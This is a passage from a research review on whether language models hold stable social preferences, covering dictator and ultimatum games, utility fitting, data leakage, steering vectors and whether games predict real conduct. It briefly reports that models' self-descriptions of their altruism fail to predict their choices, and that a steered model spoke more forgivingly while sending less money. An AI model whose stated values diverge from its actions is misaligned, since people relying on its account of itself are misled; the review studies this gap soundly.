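| Each dollar given becomes $2 | $60 | $50 | $20 |
| Each dollar given becomes 50 cents | $120 | $20 | $50 |

The player chose $50 for herself and $20 for the recipient in the first task, and $20 for herself and $50 for the recipient in the second. In the first task, she could have kept $35 and given the recipient $50, which is better for her than her second choice and no worse for the recipient. In the second task, she could have kept $80 and given the recipient $20, which is likewise better for her than her first choice and no worse for the recipient. Each choice therefore implies that she prefers it to the other, so no utility function that rises with both payoffs can fit the pair.

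The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles over many tasks. Afriat's theorem states that choices fit some utility function of this kind if and only if they satisfy GARP. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied to make the contradictions disappear. In the first task, the second outcome would have cost $45 of the $60 budget, and in the second task, the first outcome would have cost $90 of the $120 budget. Both are 75 percent, so the index is 0.75. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), this means that the player wastes up to a quarter of her budget through inconsistency. An index of 1 normally means no contradictions, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if one of the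 outcomes costs exactly the whole budget.

Language models can do well on tests of this kind. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), cited by Cook and colleagues, used budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and consumption. GPT's choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's.

However, a model can get a high score by following a very crude rule. A model that always gives away half its tokens, whatever they are worth, scores a perfect 1 because its choices maximize the product of the two payoffs. A model that keeps everything also scores 1. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that choices can satisfy GARP and still not fit a particular form of preference. It also subtracts the score that simulated choices would get on the same budgets, since some sets of budgets give choices few chances to contradict each other.

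A stable preference should also stay the same when details unrelated to the payoffs change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this with twelve models that chose between investments. The models ranked the options consistently and rejected options that were clearly worse. But moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model favored one of the original two. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and the instability showed only when two options were about equally good.

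The experiment was about risk, but near-ties also occur in sharing. If a dictator weighs both payoffs equally, an irrelevant detail could decide how she splits a fixed sum.

### From utilities to probabilities

A utility function on its own predicts the same answer every time. To fit answers that vary, researchers add a choice rule, usually this one:

probability of an option ∝ exp(utility ÷ *τ*)

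The player almost always picks the best option when *τ* is close to zero, and picks nearly at random when it is very large. Buchanan and Foster show that a language model draws its next token by the same rule, with the tokens' scores in place of utilities and the temperature in place of *τ*. The match is only mathematical, because a token's score reflects everything in the prompt that makes an answer more or less likely, not just the payoffs.

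Noise and preference are hard to separate using only one game. Suppose a dictator with $100 can either keep everything or equalize the payoffs. The table shows how often two Fehr–Schmidt players equalize.

| Game | *β* = 0.6, *τ* = 10 | *β* = 0.7, *τ* = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary gift | 73% | 73% |
| Tripled gift | 97% | 90% |

In the ordinary game, the player who is more averse to being ahead also makes more errors, so she looks identical to the other player. Only the second game distinguishes them. In the extreme case, a model that picks a number from 0 to 100 at random gives $50 on average, and a researcher who looked only at that average and assumed no errors would report a *β* of at least 1/2.

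Beliefs about the other player can also look like preferences. If a researcher fits the formula only to ultimatum offers, for example, fear of rejection will look like guilt. In a game with several rounds, a player may care about the group but contribute too little to a project that pays off at the end, because she doesn't think past the current round. If the researcher assumes that she planned ahead, her low contributions will look selfish.

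Even among people, parameters fitted to behavior in one role can mispredict behavior in the other. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes how Levine (1998) tested a formula with a single parameter for spite or altruism. Levine estimated how spiteful people are from how often responders rejected offers, then used the estimates to predict what proposers from the same population would offer. The predicted offers were substantially larger than the real ones.

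### Inequality aversion in language models

Early estimates for language models came from the ultimatum game. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) checked that models could work out both payoffs, then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the models' choices as proposers and responders. The models had higher guilt and lower envy parameters than people.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-7B, the only model they tested on fairness. Gemma divided sums from 2 to 10, a hundred times each. Corazzini and colleagues estimated an *α* of 0.454 from the lowest offer it usually accepted and a *β* of 0.542 from its average offer. For people, they cite an *α* of 0.6 to 1.0 and a *β* of 0.2 to 0.3. Giving the players a gender changed little. Female proposers had a slightly lower *α* and a higher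 *β*, and average offers stayed between 46 and 48 percent of the sum in every pairing.

The estimated *α* of 0.454 doesn't fit Gemma's own answers. A player with that *α* would reject any offer below about 24 percent, but Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 leaves the responder 8 behind, so *α* can be at most 1/8. The estimate may be an average over different sums, and accepting 1 out of 3 is compatible with any *α* up to 1. The value of *β* is also doubtful because it comes from ultimatum offers, which may reflect fear of rejection. The conclusion that Gemma hardly punishes unfair offers is safe, because it follows directly from the acceptances and doesn't depend on either parameter.

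Cook and colleagues avoided the problem of rejection by fitting the formula to dictator games, using the choice rule above. They obtained estimates for nine open models. The table shows the estimates for four of these models, converted from the published logarithms.

| Model | Aversion to being ahead | Aversion to being behind |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
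| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |

They compare these with a meta-analysis of human experiments, in which both parameters are between 0.4 and 0.5, and conclude that all the models except Maverick are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

The direction is plausible, since most of the models often gave about half. The sizes are much less certain. A player whose aversion to being ahead is greater than 1 would destroy a dollar of her own to narrow the gap by a dollar. Players in the dictator game never had that option, and equal splits alone imply only a value of at least 1/2. The rest of the estimate depends on how tightly the gifts cluster around half and on the assumed form of the noise. Converted from logarithms, the noise is between a quarter and two fifths of the sum, though Cook and colleagues consider it small. With Phi 4's estimates, the formula predicts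 a gift of 40 percent about half as often as an equal split.

Gemma 3 gave nothing every time in these games, so the method produced no estimate for it. Its answers show only that its aversion to being ahead is at most 1/2. The estimates for the other models apply only to one description of the game, because disguising the game as a currency trade moved their answers toward keeping everything.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

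Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, made the most thorough attempt to test fitted preferences in other games. They published it in October 2026 and call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. It estimates what a language model values together with how it departs from the best choice, so that errors are less likely to pass for preferences. In slightly simplified notation, its utility function is

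utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own + *a* × other's] − *q* × gap + *e* × environment

The first two payoffs are in tokens, the gap is the difference between them, and the environment is a separate score that nobody receives as money. Altruism, *a*, ranges from 0 for a player who counts only her own payoff to 1 for a player who counts only the other's. The weight *q* is positive if she dislikes inequality and negative if she seeks it. *m*, *e* and the absolute value of *q* add up to 1, so each measures a relative priority.

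Five more parameters describe how the player chooses:

- how closely her choices follow the utilities;
- how much she discounts later rounds;
- how often she considers only the current round;
- how strongly she tends to repeat or avoid her last choice;
- how often she picks at random.

Abels and colleagues fitted all of these at once. For each candidate set of values, they calculated the probability of each choice the language model made, and gave more weight to sets that made those choices likely. They started by assuming that careful, far-sighted play was more likely, so they attributed a choice to error only when the data supported it.

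### Three dilemmas and fifteen choice tasks

The language model played three games with a scripted partner. Each lasted one to five rounds, and in every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

| Game | What the number means | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Tokens contributed | Each token returns less than 1 to the giver, but more than 1 to the two players together |
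| Collective risk | Tokens contributed | If the total falls below a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept |
| Shared resource | Effort spent on extraction | Heavy extraction lowers everyone's return and can exhaust the stock |

Abels and colleagues told the model its partner's rule in the prompt, such as copying the model's last move. This largely removes the problem of beliefs, since the model doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. They drew 500 scenarios per game with different payoffs, starting wealth and environmental effects. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harmed the environment, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment. They ran 100 scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once.

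They also gave the models fifteen choice tasks without a strategic partner, ten from earlier research and five new ones. The tasks included simple dictator choices, budgets with varying prices, and choices between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental organization or using them to retire European emission permits. Each full round contained 220 decisions.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each played without a persona and with 24 personas. The personas combined different priorities for money, equality and the environment, which the prompts expressed in words. For example, one persona cared only about other people's material outcomes, and another wanted the gap between the players to be as large as possible. Of the 24 personas, 23 corresponded to definite values of the parameters.

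### Choice tasks that didn't predict play

Without a persona, all three models looked far more altruistic in the choice tasks than in the games. In the tasks, they weighed their own and the recipient's payoffs about equally, so *a* was close to 0.5, but in every game *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the tasks and much lower in the games. It was near zero for all three models in the shared resource game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

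This difference is large enough to reverse a choice. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and only money matters. Contributing then raises the giver's utility if 0.8*a* > 0.4(1 − *a*), or *a* > 1/3. The model would therefore contribute everything under the value of *a* estimated from the tasks, but nothing under the value estimated from the games.

Abels and colleagues checked the predictions in the final round, where poor planning can't explain a mismatch because there is no future to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language models earned more for themselves than the utility function fitted to the tasks predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they did well and their partners did badly.

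The setting might explain why a model behaves differently in the games than in the choice tasks. The recipient in a choice task is passive, while the partner in a game has their own income and makes choices too. People might also share less with such a partner, and the utility function has no term for that. In the choice tasks, tokens for the environment go to an organization or pay for emission permits, but in the games the environmental outcome is a number in experimental units. A model that gives the environment less weight in the games isn't necessarily inconsistent.

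The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings, which seems to contradict Cook and colleagues. The difference in models could explain the disagreement, but so could the difference in tasks. When the sum is fixed, a player with *a* equal to 0.5 needs only a tiny dislike of inequality to choose half, so an ordinary dictator game can't separate this player from one with a strong aversion to being ahead. When prices vary, the player with the tiny dislike gives more when giving is cheap and accepts a large gap if the total is higher.

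With personas, the estimates matched the instructions fairly well. Across all parameters, the correlation between intended and estimated values was 0.92 in the collective risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the shared resource game and 0.83 in the choice tasks. The next table shows average estimates for personas with some of the clearest instructions.

| Parameter | Intended | Games | Choice tasks |
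|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altruism (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (*a*) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on payoffs (*m*) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight on inequality (*q*) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weight on the environment (*e*) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the choice tasks, models whose persona had no concern for the environment still gave it a weight of about 0.2. In the shared resource game, models told to care only about the environment gave it too little weight, an average of 0.42, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective risk game.

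Moderate instructions were harder to recover. Intended weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on payoffs led to nearly the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. Someone who writes a persona to represent a user's priorities can therefore expect a model to act on the main priority, but not to weigh the priorities against each other as intended.

### Fits that carried over to another dilemma

Second, a fit from one game helped to predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues kept all the parameters estimated in one game fixed and recalculated the best choices under the rules of the next. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who has the persona's intended preferences and almost never errs.

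The transferred fits usually predicted the exact choice at least as well as the ideal player did. Qwen's fits were modestly less accurate than the ideal player when applied to the shared resource game, as were Muse's when transferred from that game to the public goods game. In every transfer, the fits gave the observed choices a higher probability than the ideal player did. Results for the balance of payoffs were more mixed, and every transfer from the shared resource game to the public goods game did worse than the ideal player on that measure. Fits from the collective risk game transferred best for all three models, perhaps because that game shares a personal cost with one of the other games and the danger of a collective loss with the other.

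The higher probabilities are weak evidence that preferences carried over, because the ideal player is an easy baseline to beat. It assigns almost no probability to anything except its preferred choice, so any method that allows for errors does better whenever the model chooses something else. A better baseline would combine the intended preferences with the errors estimated in the first game. Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison within each game by fixing the preferences at their intended values and refitting only the errors. The full fit still predicted new scenarios better, which suggests that the estimated preferences contain information about how the models depart from their instructions.

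The estimated weights also agreed across games. Among the personas, a weight estimated in one game correlated with the same weight in another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. The choice tasks predicted the weights on payoffs and the environment less well than another game did. For Gemma and Qwen, they predicted the altruism weight about as well as another game did, so they fail mainly at predicting how altruistic a model is when it hasn't been told what to value.

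Much of this agreement comes from the personas. A model told to care only about other people will do so in any game whose rules it understands, so it will look consistent. The runs without a persona are a better test of a model's own tendencies, but there are only three per game, one for each model. These runs showed very low altruism in all three dilemmas, but the environment had more weight in the collective risk game than in the shared resource game.

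The utility function also makes comparisons with people difficult. When it is rewritten in Fehr–Schmidt terms, aversion to being ahead is always at least as large as aversion to being behind, because altruism adds to the first and subtracts from the second. In the human estimates that Corazzini and colleagues cite, aversion to being behind is larger. To fit typical people as closely as it can, the formula would have to set their altruism to zero, and it would still make the two aversions equal. Separate weights for being ahead and behind, as in the Charness–Rabin formula, would fix this.

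Abels and colleagues described each game and worded each persona in only one way, so they can't tell whether their estimates would hold with a new description. They also note that their method can't guarantee a unique division between preferences and errors. The models' partners followed fixed, disclosed rules. If a partner's intentions were unknown, a model's wrong guesses about them could again look like selfishness or generosity.

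## Telling a recalled result, a learned norm and a preference apart

A model that gives away half of $100 may be repeating a result from published experiments, doing what people consider appropriate, or giving weight to what the recipient gets. All three explanations predict the same answer in the ordinary dictator game, but they predict different answers when the researcher changes the game.

| Change | Recalled result | Learned norm | Preference about payoffs |
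|---|---|---|---|
| New story and numbers, same incentives | The known result disappears if the model no longer recognizes the game | Same choice, unless the new story changes what seems appropriate | Same choice |
| Each dollar given is worth more or less to the recipient | Little or no response | The gift changes only if a different gift now seems appropriate | The gift changes with the price |
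| A different game | The result known for that game | The norm for that game | Choices fit the same weights |

Niszczota and Antoniou present a formula for norm-following in which discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall. If the norm is to give half of $100, a gift of *g* is worth

value = (100 − *g*) − *γ* × (50 − *g*)², for gifts up to $50

The parameter *γ* measures how strongly the player wants to follow the norm. Her best gift is 50 − 1 ÷ (2*γ*) dollars, or $40 if *γ* is 0.05. The recipient's payoff isn't in the formula, so the player still gives $40 when each dollar she gives is tripled, unless the tripling changes which gift people consider appropriate.

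### The data-leakage argument

The best-known dispute about recall concerns a naming game, in which players don't share money. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a program repeatedly paired models from a population. Each model picked a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Although the models interacted only in pairs, whole populations settled on one name. The researchers described this as a social convention that emerged without central coordination.

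Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied in May 2025 that the models might simply be reproducing research from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each model three questions ten times:

- whether the setup resembled a known model or theory in social science;
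- what the best move was after a success;
- how the game would converge globally.

Most models recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognize the structure behind unusual symbols. They suggest inventing a completely new game and see no general solution without strict control over the training data.

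The original researchers responded in June with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, every answer was one player, whereas most research on this game involves populations. If players had rigidly repeated their first success, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the population would never have agreed. Small groups that always chose another name could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the other players were just repeating whatever had worked.

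This is a good reply to the claim that the models were following a remembered script, but it leaves open how much of the agreement came from shared habits. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf ran a similar game in which all players at first saw ten names in the same order. Six of his twelve models agreed at the earliest point he could detect, after 50 interactions. When he gave each player its own order, the five of these with complete records needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name as before. The players evidently shared a favorite name but also had to adjust to each other.

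The reply is less reassuring for games of sharing. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game in which no name is the known answer, and they acknowledge that leakage may prevent researchers from testing models with the ultimatum game. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers cited existing literature as the basis for their ultimatum choices, though such statements are weak evidence of what caused the choices.

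Recall also doesn't explain very well why most models favor an equal split in the dictator game. In Engel's meta-analysis, about twice as many people gave nothing as gave exactly half, so a model that reproduced those results would often give nothing. The models could still be recalling a simplified claim that people share fairly.

### Making the known result unprofitable

Bin Tareaf also asked his models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, to name the games they played. Their answers didn't predict their behavior, so a model may recognize a game without relying on prior knowledge of it.

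A better test changes the payoffs so that the familiar choice is no longer the profitable one. In one version of the ultimatum game, responders received 40 points if they rejected an offer. Every model faced the same fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. A responder maximizing its points should reject any offer below 40.

When rejecting an offer paid 40 points, only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, clearly chose the larger payoff. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this cutoff a memorized boundary, because people in the ordinary ultimatum game often reject offers below about a third of the total.

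A slight concern for the proposer would explain Qwen3-32B's choices equally well. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points and the proposer gains 67. In the Charness–Rabin formula, a player who gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0.11 accepts 33 and 37 but rejects 30. Such a player also accepts every positive offer in the ordinary game, where Qwen3-32B had no threshold either. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the proposer the same amount whether or not the responder rejects. Concern for the proposer would then be no reason to accept 33, while a memorized boundary would not move.

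A repeated prisoner's dilemma provides clearer evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version defecting only lowers the player's score. Three of the ten models with usable results made this mistake.

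Some choices fit none of the three explanations. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Researchers should rule out such effects before asking whether a choice reflects a recalled result, a learned norm or a preference.

### Measuring what people consider appropriate

To test whether a model follows a norm, researchers need to measure the norm separately. In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate all eleven whole-pound splits of £10, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants could earn a 50-pence bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common answer. This method, developed by Krupka and Weber, pays people to report what others think rather than their own opinion.

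Participants considered the equal split most appropriate whether a person made the offer or a language model made it on someone's behalf, though they rated the models' offers less appropriate overall. A model that gives half therefore does what people find most appropriate, but that might not be why it gives half.

A researcher can tell a learned norm from a preference by changing the norm and the payoffs separately. If the prompt says that the dictator earned the money, and people rate smaller gifts as more appropriate in that case, a model that follows the norm would give less, while one that cares only about the two payoffs would give the same amount. If each dollar given is tripled and people still consider $50 most appropriate, a model that follows the norm would give the same amount as before, while one that wants equal payoffs would give half as much. Asking the model for its own ratings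 in a separate request would show whether it has learned the same norm as people.

Moral wording can also change what seems appropriate without changing the payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compared neutral, moral and risk-related descriptions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The description significantly changed cooperation, and the moral version raised average payoffs when two models played each other. The change in cooperation fits a learned norm better than a fixed preference about payoffs, though a model may also treat moral language as an instruction. Dong and colleagues didn't measure appropriateness, so their results can't show whether their rewordings changed it.

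Researchers can adapt existing experiments to vary the price of giving. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses choices from Charness and Rabin's work, such as whether the dictator keeps 600 while the other player gets 400, or keeps 300 while the other player gets 700. By choosing the second option, the dictator gives up 300 to give the other player 300 more. Other versions could make the same sacrifice worth 100 or 900 to the other player, with new amounts so that the model can't recall the published choices.

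### Prompts that differ in one word

Researchers can also look for the causes of giving inside a model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent of the money when the prompt said "You are a generous decision maker", 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous", and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word.

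The researchers then traced the difference in four steps:

1. They recorded the model's activations under both prompts and subtracted one set from the other.
2. They broke this difference down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as a combination of a small number of features. Many features correspond to recognizable words or ideas.
3. They kept features that differed in the same direction across this pair and eight variations, such as a sum of $20 or the word "egoistic". From these they selected the 2,048 features with the largest average difference, about 0.02 percent of all features.
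4. They ran the model under one prompt while giving the selected features the values they had under the other prompt.

Swapping the features moved gifts strongly toward those made under the other prompt. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems, such as school mathematics. Setting these features to their values under the selfish prompt lowered gifts under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. The same change to 327 features linked to quick judgments lowered gifts by only 1.0 point.

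The researchers also combined the two groups of features into a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activations. Under the neutral prompt, adding it moved gifts toward an equal split and subtracting it moved them toward zero. The vector affected other games too. As the trustor, Llama normally sent 16.4 percent of its money, but it sent 43.2 percent when they added the vector and 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't just make all numbers larger.

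### Whether the features explain the usual gift

These results show that changing the features changes Llama's gift, but they don't show that the features cause the gift it makes when nobody tells it to be generous or selfish.

Calling Llama selfish lowered its average gift by 24.3 percentage points from the neutral level, while calling it generous raised it by only 2.7, so the features may mainly carry the effect of the word "selfish". About two thirds of the selected features that promoted words about strategy promoted words the researchers classified as self-interested, such as "zero" and "minimal".

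A more direct test would switch the features off under the neutral prompt, or hold them at their average values across unrelated texts. If Llama still gave about 46 percent, something else would be causing its usual gift. The swaps used only the generous and selfish prompts, and the steering experiments added to the model's normal activity, so neither shows whether the features cause the gift under the neutral prompt.

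It is also doubtful that the vector represents altruism. Adding it made Llama demand a higher minimum offer as a responder in the ultimatum game, but a player who cares more about the proposer should accept less. A stronger attachment to equal splits, which could be a learned norm or inequality aversion, fits both this result and the larger gifts. The study also changed the value of each dollar given. Equal payoffs would require a gift of $20 if each dollar becomes $4 and $80 if it becomes 25 cents, while a rule to give half would keep the gift at $50. Adding the vector raised gifts in both versions, but distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the final amounts.

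Llama's normal choices also don't easily fit one stable preference. As a dictator it gave almost half, but as a trustor it sent only 16.4 percent, even though each dollar tripled and some might come back. A trustor who wants equal payoffs and expects no return would send 25 percent if the other player starts with nothing.

### Steering with a vector from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang ran similar experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B in *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026). They built their altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas about subjects such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma after instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, and the vector was the average difference in its activations between the two kinds of instructions.

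Adding the vector raised the model's average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. This is better evidence of a general representation of altruism than a vector built from dictator prompts would provide, because this vector came from moral dilemmas. But this vector also came from instructions, so it might represent "answer as an altruistic person would" rather than the model's own tendency.

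Subtracting the vector had weaker effects. Gifts fell slightly at first, but subtracting more than twice the vector made the model offer more in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. Strong steering also damaged the model's answers. Some mixed English and Chinese, and in others the reasons didn't match the final choice.

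Without any instruction, Qwen's activations and answers resembled those under the selfish instructions, whereas Llama gave about as much as it did under the generous ones. Qwen's default also varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B gave significantly more than people in their dictator game, but the $15 it gave here is about half the usual human gift. There may therefore be no single default for an internal mechanism to explain.

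Steering sometimes changed the model's language more than its choices. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could pay compensation. At the strongest steering setting, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers three times as altruistic as those without steering, but the payment rose by only 50%. A separate vector for forgiveness made the model's language more forgiving toward a partner who had betrayed it, yet the model sent that partner less money. Its answers described small amounts as a careful way to rebuild trust.

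Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others, which changed the model's predictions about other players more than the original altruism vector did. The model therefore seems to represent its own giving partly separately from other people's. This separation could help researchers tell whether a trustor sends more out of generosity or because it expects more back.

### What counts as a preference

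Some researchers think models only reproduce patterns from their training text or follow the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) contrasts people, whose preferences seem to come with desires, with models, which are given a preference in the prompt. The study assigned models four preferences and had them choose between ways of dividing money. The models did poorly with the less common preferences, altruism and concern for the common interest.

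The opposing view is that a stable disposition that causes choices counts as a preference, wherever it came from. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices without asking how they acquired them. People also learn from their culture and from research. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention evidence that economics students are more likely than others to choose as theory predicts, and call this a human form of data leakage. If learning from text ruled out having a preference, it would be hard to explain how students who learn from a textbook can still have one.

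The second view is more convincing about where preferences can come from, but the evidence on altruism doesn't yet meet its standard. The steering experiments show that internal patterns can cause two small models to give more, but not that these patterns are stable across situations or produce the models' usual gifts. Abels and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models, which looked altruistic in simple choice tasks but selfish in games.

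Bin Tareaf sees evidence of "anything like a preference over outcomes" only when a model has a threshold that moves with the incentives. R1-Distill was the only model that clearly met this standard, and it did so by collecting the most points for itself. This is evidence that it responds to its own payoff, but not that it has a preference about other players' payoffs.

For most models, "usually gives half when asked to divide money" is therefore more accurate than "prefers equality". It would be reasonable to say that a model prefers equality if, without being given a persona, it adjusted its gifts sensibly to the price of giving, did the same in unfamiliar games, and stopped doing so when researchers switched off the features responsible.

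## Checking whether games predict conduct in realistic allocation tasks

A model that always gives half in the dictator game might still divide a relief budget or an inheritance very differently. Economists have long had the same worry about people, and their results are a useful guide to what we can expect games to predict.

### What games predict about people

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarizes six reasons from Levitt and List (2007) why behavior in these games may not carry over to ordinary life. Experimenters watch the participants, whose choices are rarely anonymous. The context affects those choices, and nobody can fully control it. The stakes differ from those in real life, the participants differ from the people who usually make such decisions, and the rules limit their options and the time they have.

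Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the link directly by following the same participants over three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things like giving money to charity. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, all versions of the four games in this report. On the third, as they left the laboratory, each met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Their play explained neither their behavior in these situations nor the past behavior they had reported. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), keeps this conclusion.

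Of 26 earlier studies, 7 found significant correlations between behavior in a game and behavior outside it, 5 found none and 14 had mixed results. Journals may favor positive findings, however. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that a later meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.14. At that size, play in a game accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behavior elsewhere.

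Wang and Navarro-Martinez improved on this by making the dictator game more like the situation they wanted to predict. They changed the laboratory game step by step, so that the recipient was in real need, the dictators had earned their money, and the request was made face to face. They also paid students €15 in small bills and coins, then had a research assistant ask them for a charity donation as they crossed a campus square. Each change made the game better at predicting these donations. But the changes didn't help predict who later clicked on a link about volunteering, so the improved game seems to have measured how people respond to a request for money rather than a general concern for others.

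Some of the six reasons matter less for models. A researcher can test the same model that a company deploys, with the same system prompt, so the participants don't have to differ from the decision makers. The other reasons still apply, because answering a prompt with one number from 0 to 100 has little in common with managing somebody's budget for a week.

### What a test on models needs

To test whether games predict a model's conduct, researchers have to give the same models both the games and a realistic task. For example, an agent could manage $1,000 for its user's project and be allowed to give some of it to another team that has run out of money. With six games and several outcomes to compare, some pair will probably correlate by chance, so the researcher writes down a prediction before running the task, such as that models that give more in the dictator game will also give more to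 the other team.

The test also needs enough models, because the sample size is the number of models and not the number of answers. Suppose 24 models show a correlation of 0.3. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to convert the correlation, *r*, into a quantity that is roughly normally distributed:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(number of models − 3)

Here *z* is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.12 to 0.74. This converts back to correlations from about −0.12 to 0.63, so the games could be useless or fairly good predictors. With an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval would exclude zero only if the study had at least 44 models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size would require about 85. Models from one developer may behave alike, and would then count for less than the same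 number of unrelated models.

Noisy measurements weaken correlations too. If 60 percent of the variance in each measure reflects real differences between models and the rest is chance, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.3 on average. Researchers can reduce this noise more easily with models than with people, by averaging a model's choices over many wordings and runs.

### Self-descriptions and forced choices

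In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The first was an adapted implicit association test, in which models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The second was a questionnaire in which models rated statements about themselves. The third was a set of 17 scenarios in which models chose between two options, such as spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move.

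On average, the models scored 0.87 out of 1 on word sorting. They rated their own altruism at 77.5 percent of the scale and chose the option that helped others 65.6 percent of the time.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word sorting and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word sorting and self-description | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-description and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

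Andric concludes that what models say about their values doesn't predict what they will do. That conclusion is too strong, as Andric partly acknowledges, because the intervals don't rule out a fairly close relationship. A pilot study with eight models had found a correlation of −0.63 between word sorting and choices, and the direction changed when more models were included. The word test is also unlikely to be a good predictor, since any model that knows what "generous" means will score close to 1.

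Andric interprets the 12-point gap between self-description and choices as overconfidence, but the two percentages measure different things. A model that rates a statement 6 out of 7 scores 83 percent, but that rating isn't a prediction that it will make the helpful choice 83 percent of the time. A fairer test would ask each model to predict how many of the 17 helpful options it will choose.

The forced choices are only slightly more realistic than a game. They describe everyday situations, but the model answers with a single letter and nothing happens afterwards. The model is also advising a friend, so a cautious answer may be good advice. Yet in a scenario where a stranger is drowning, a model that recommends waiting for help instead of swimming out counts as selfish. Another scenario is a dictator game with a choice between $10 for one person and nothing for the other, or $5 each. Andric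 offered a balanced third option in an earlier version, and every model chose it every time. Removing that option made the models easier to tell apart, but it also removed the choice they would normally have made.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire items into more realistic, detailed situations, which models answered in their own words. The models' self-reports still didn't predict these answers.

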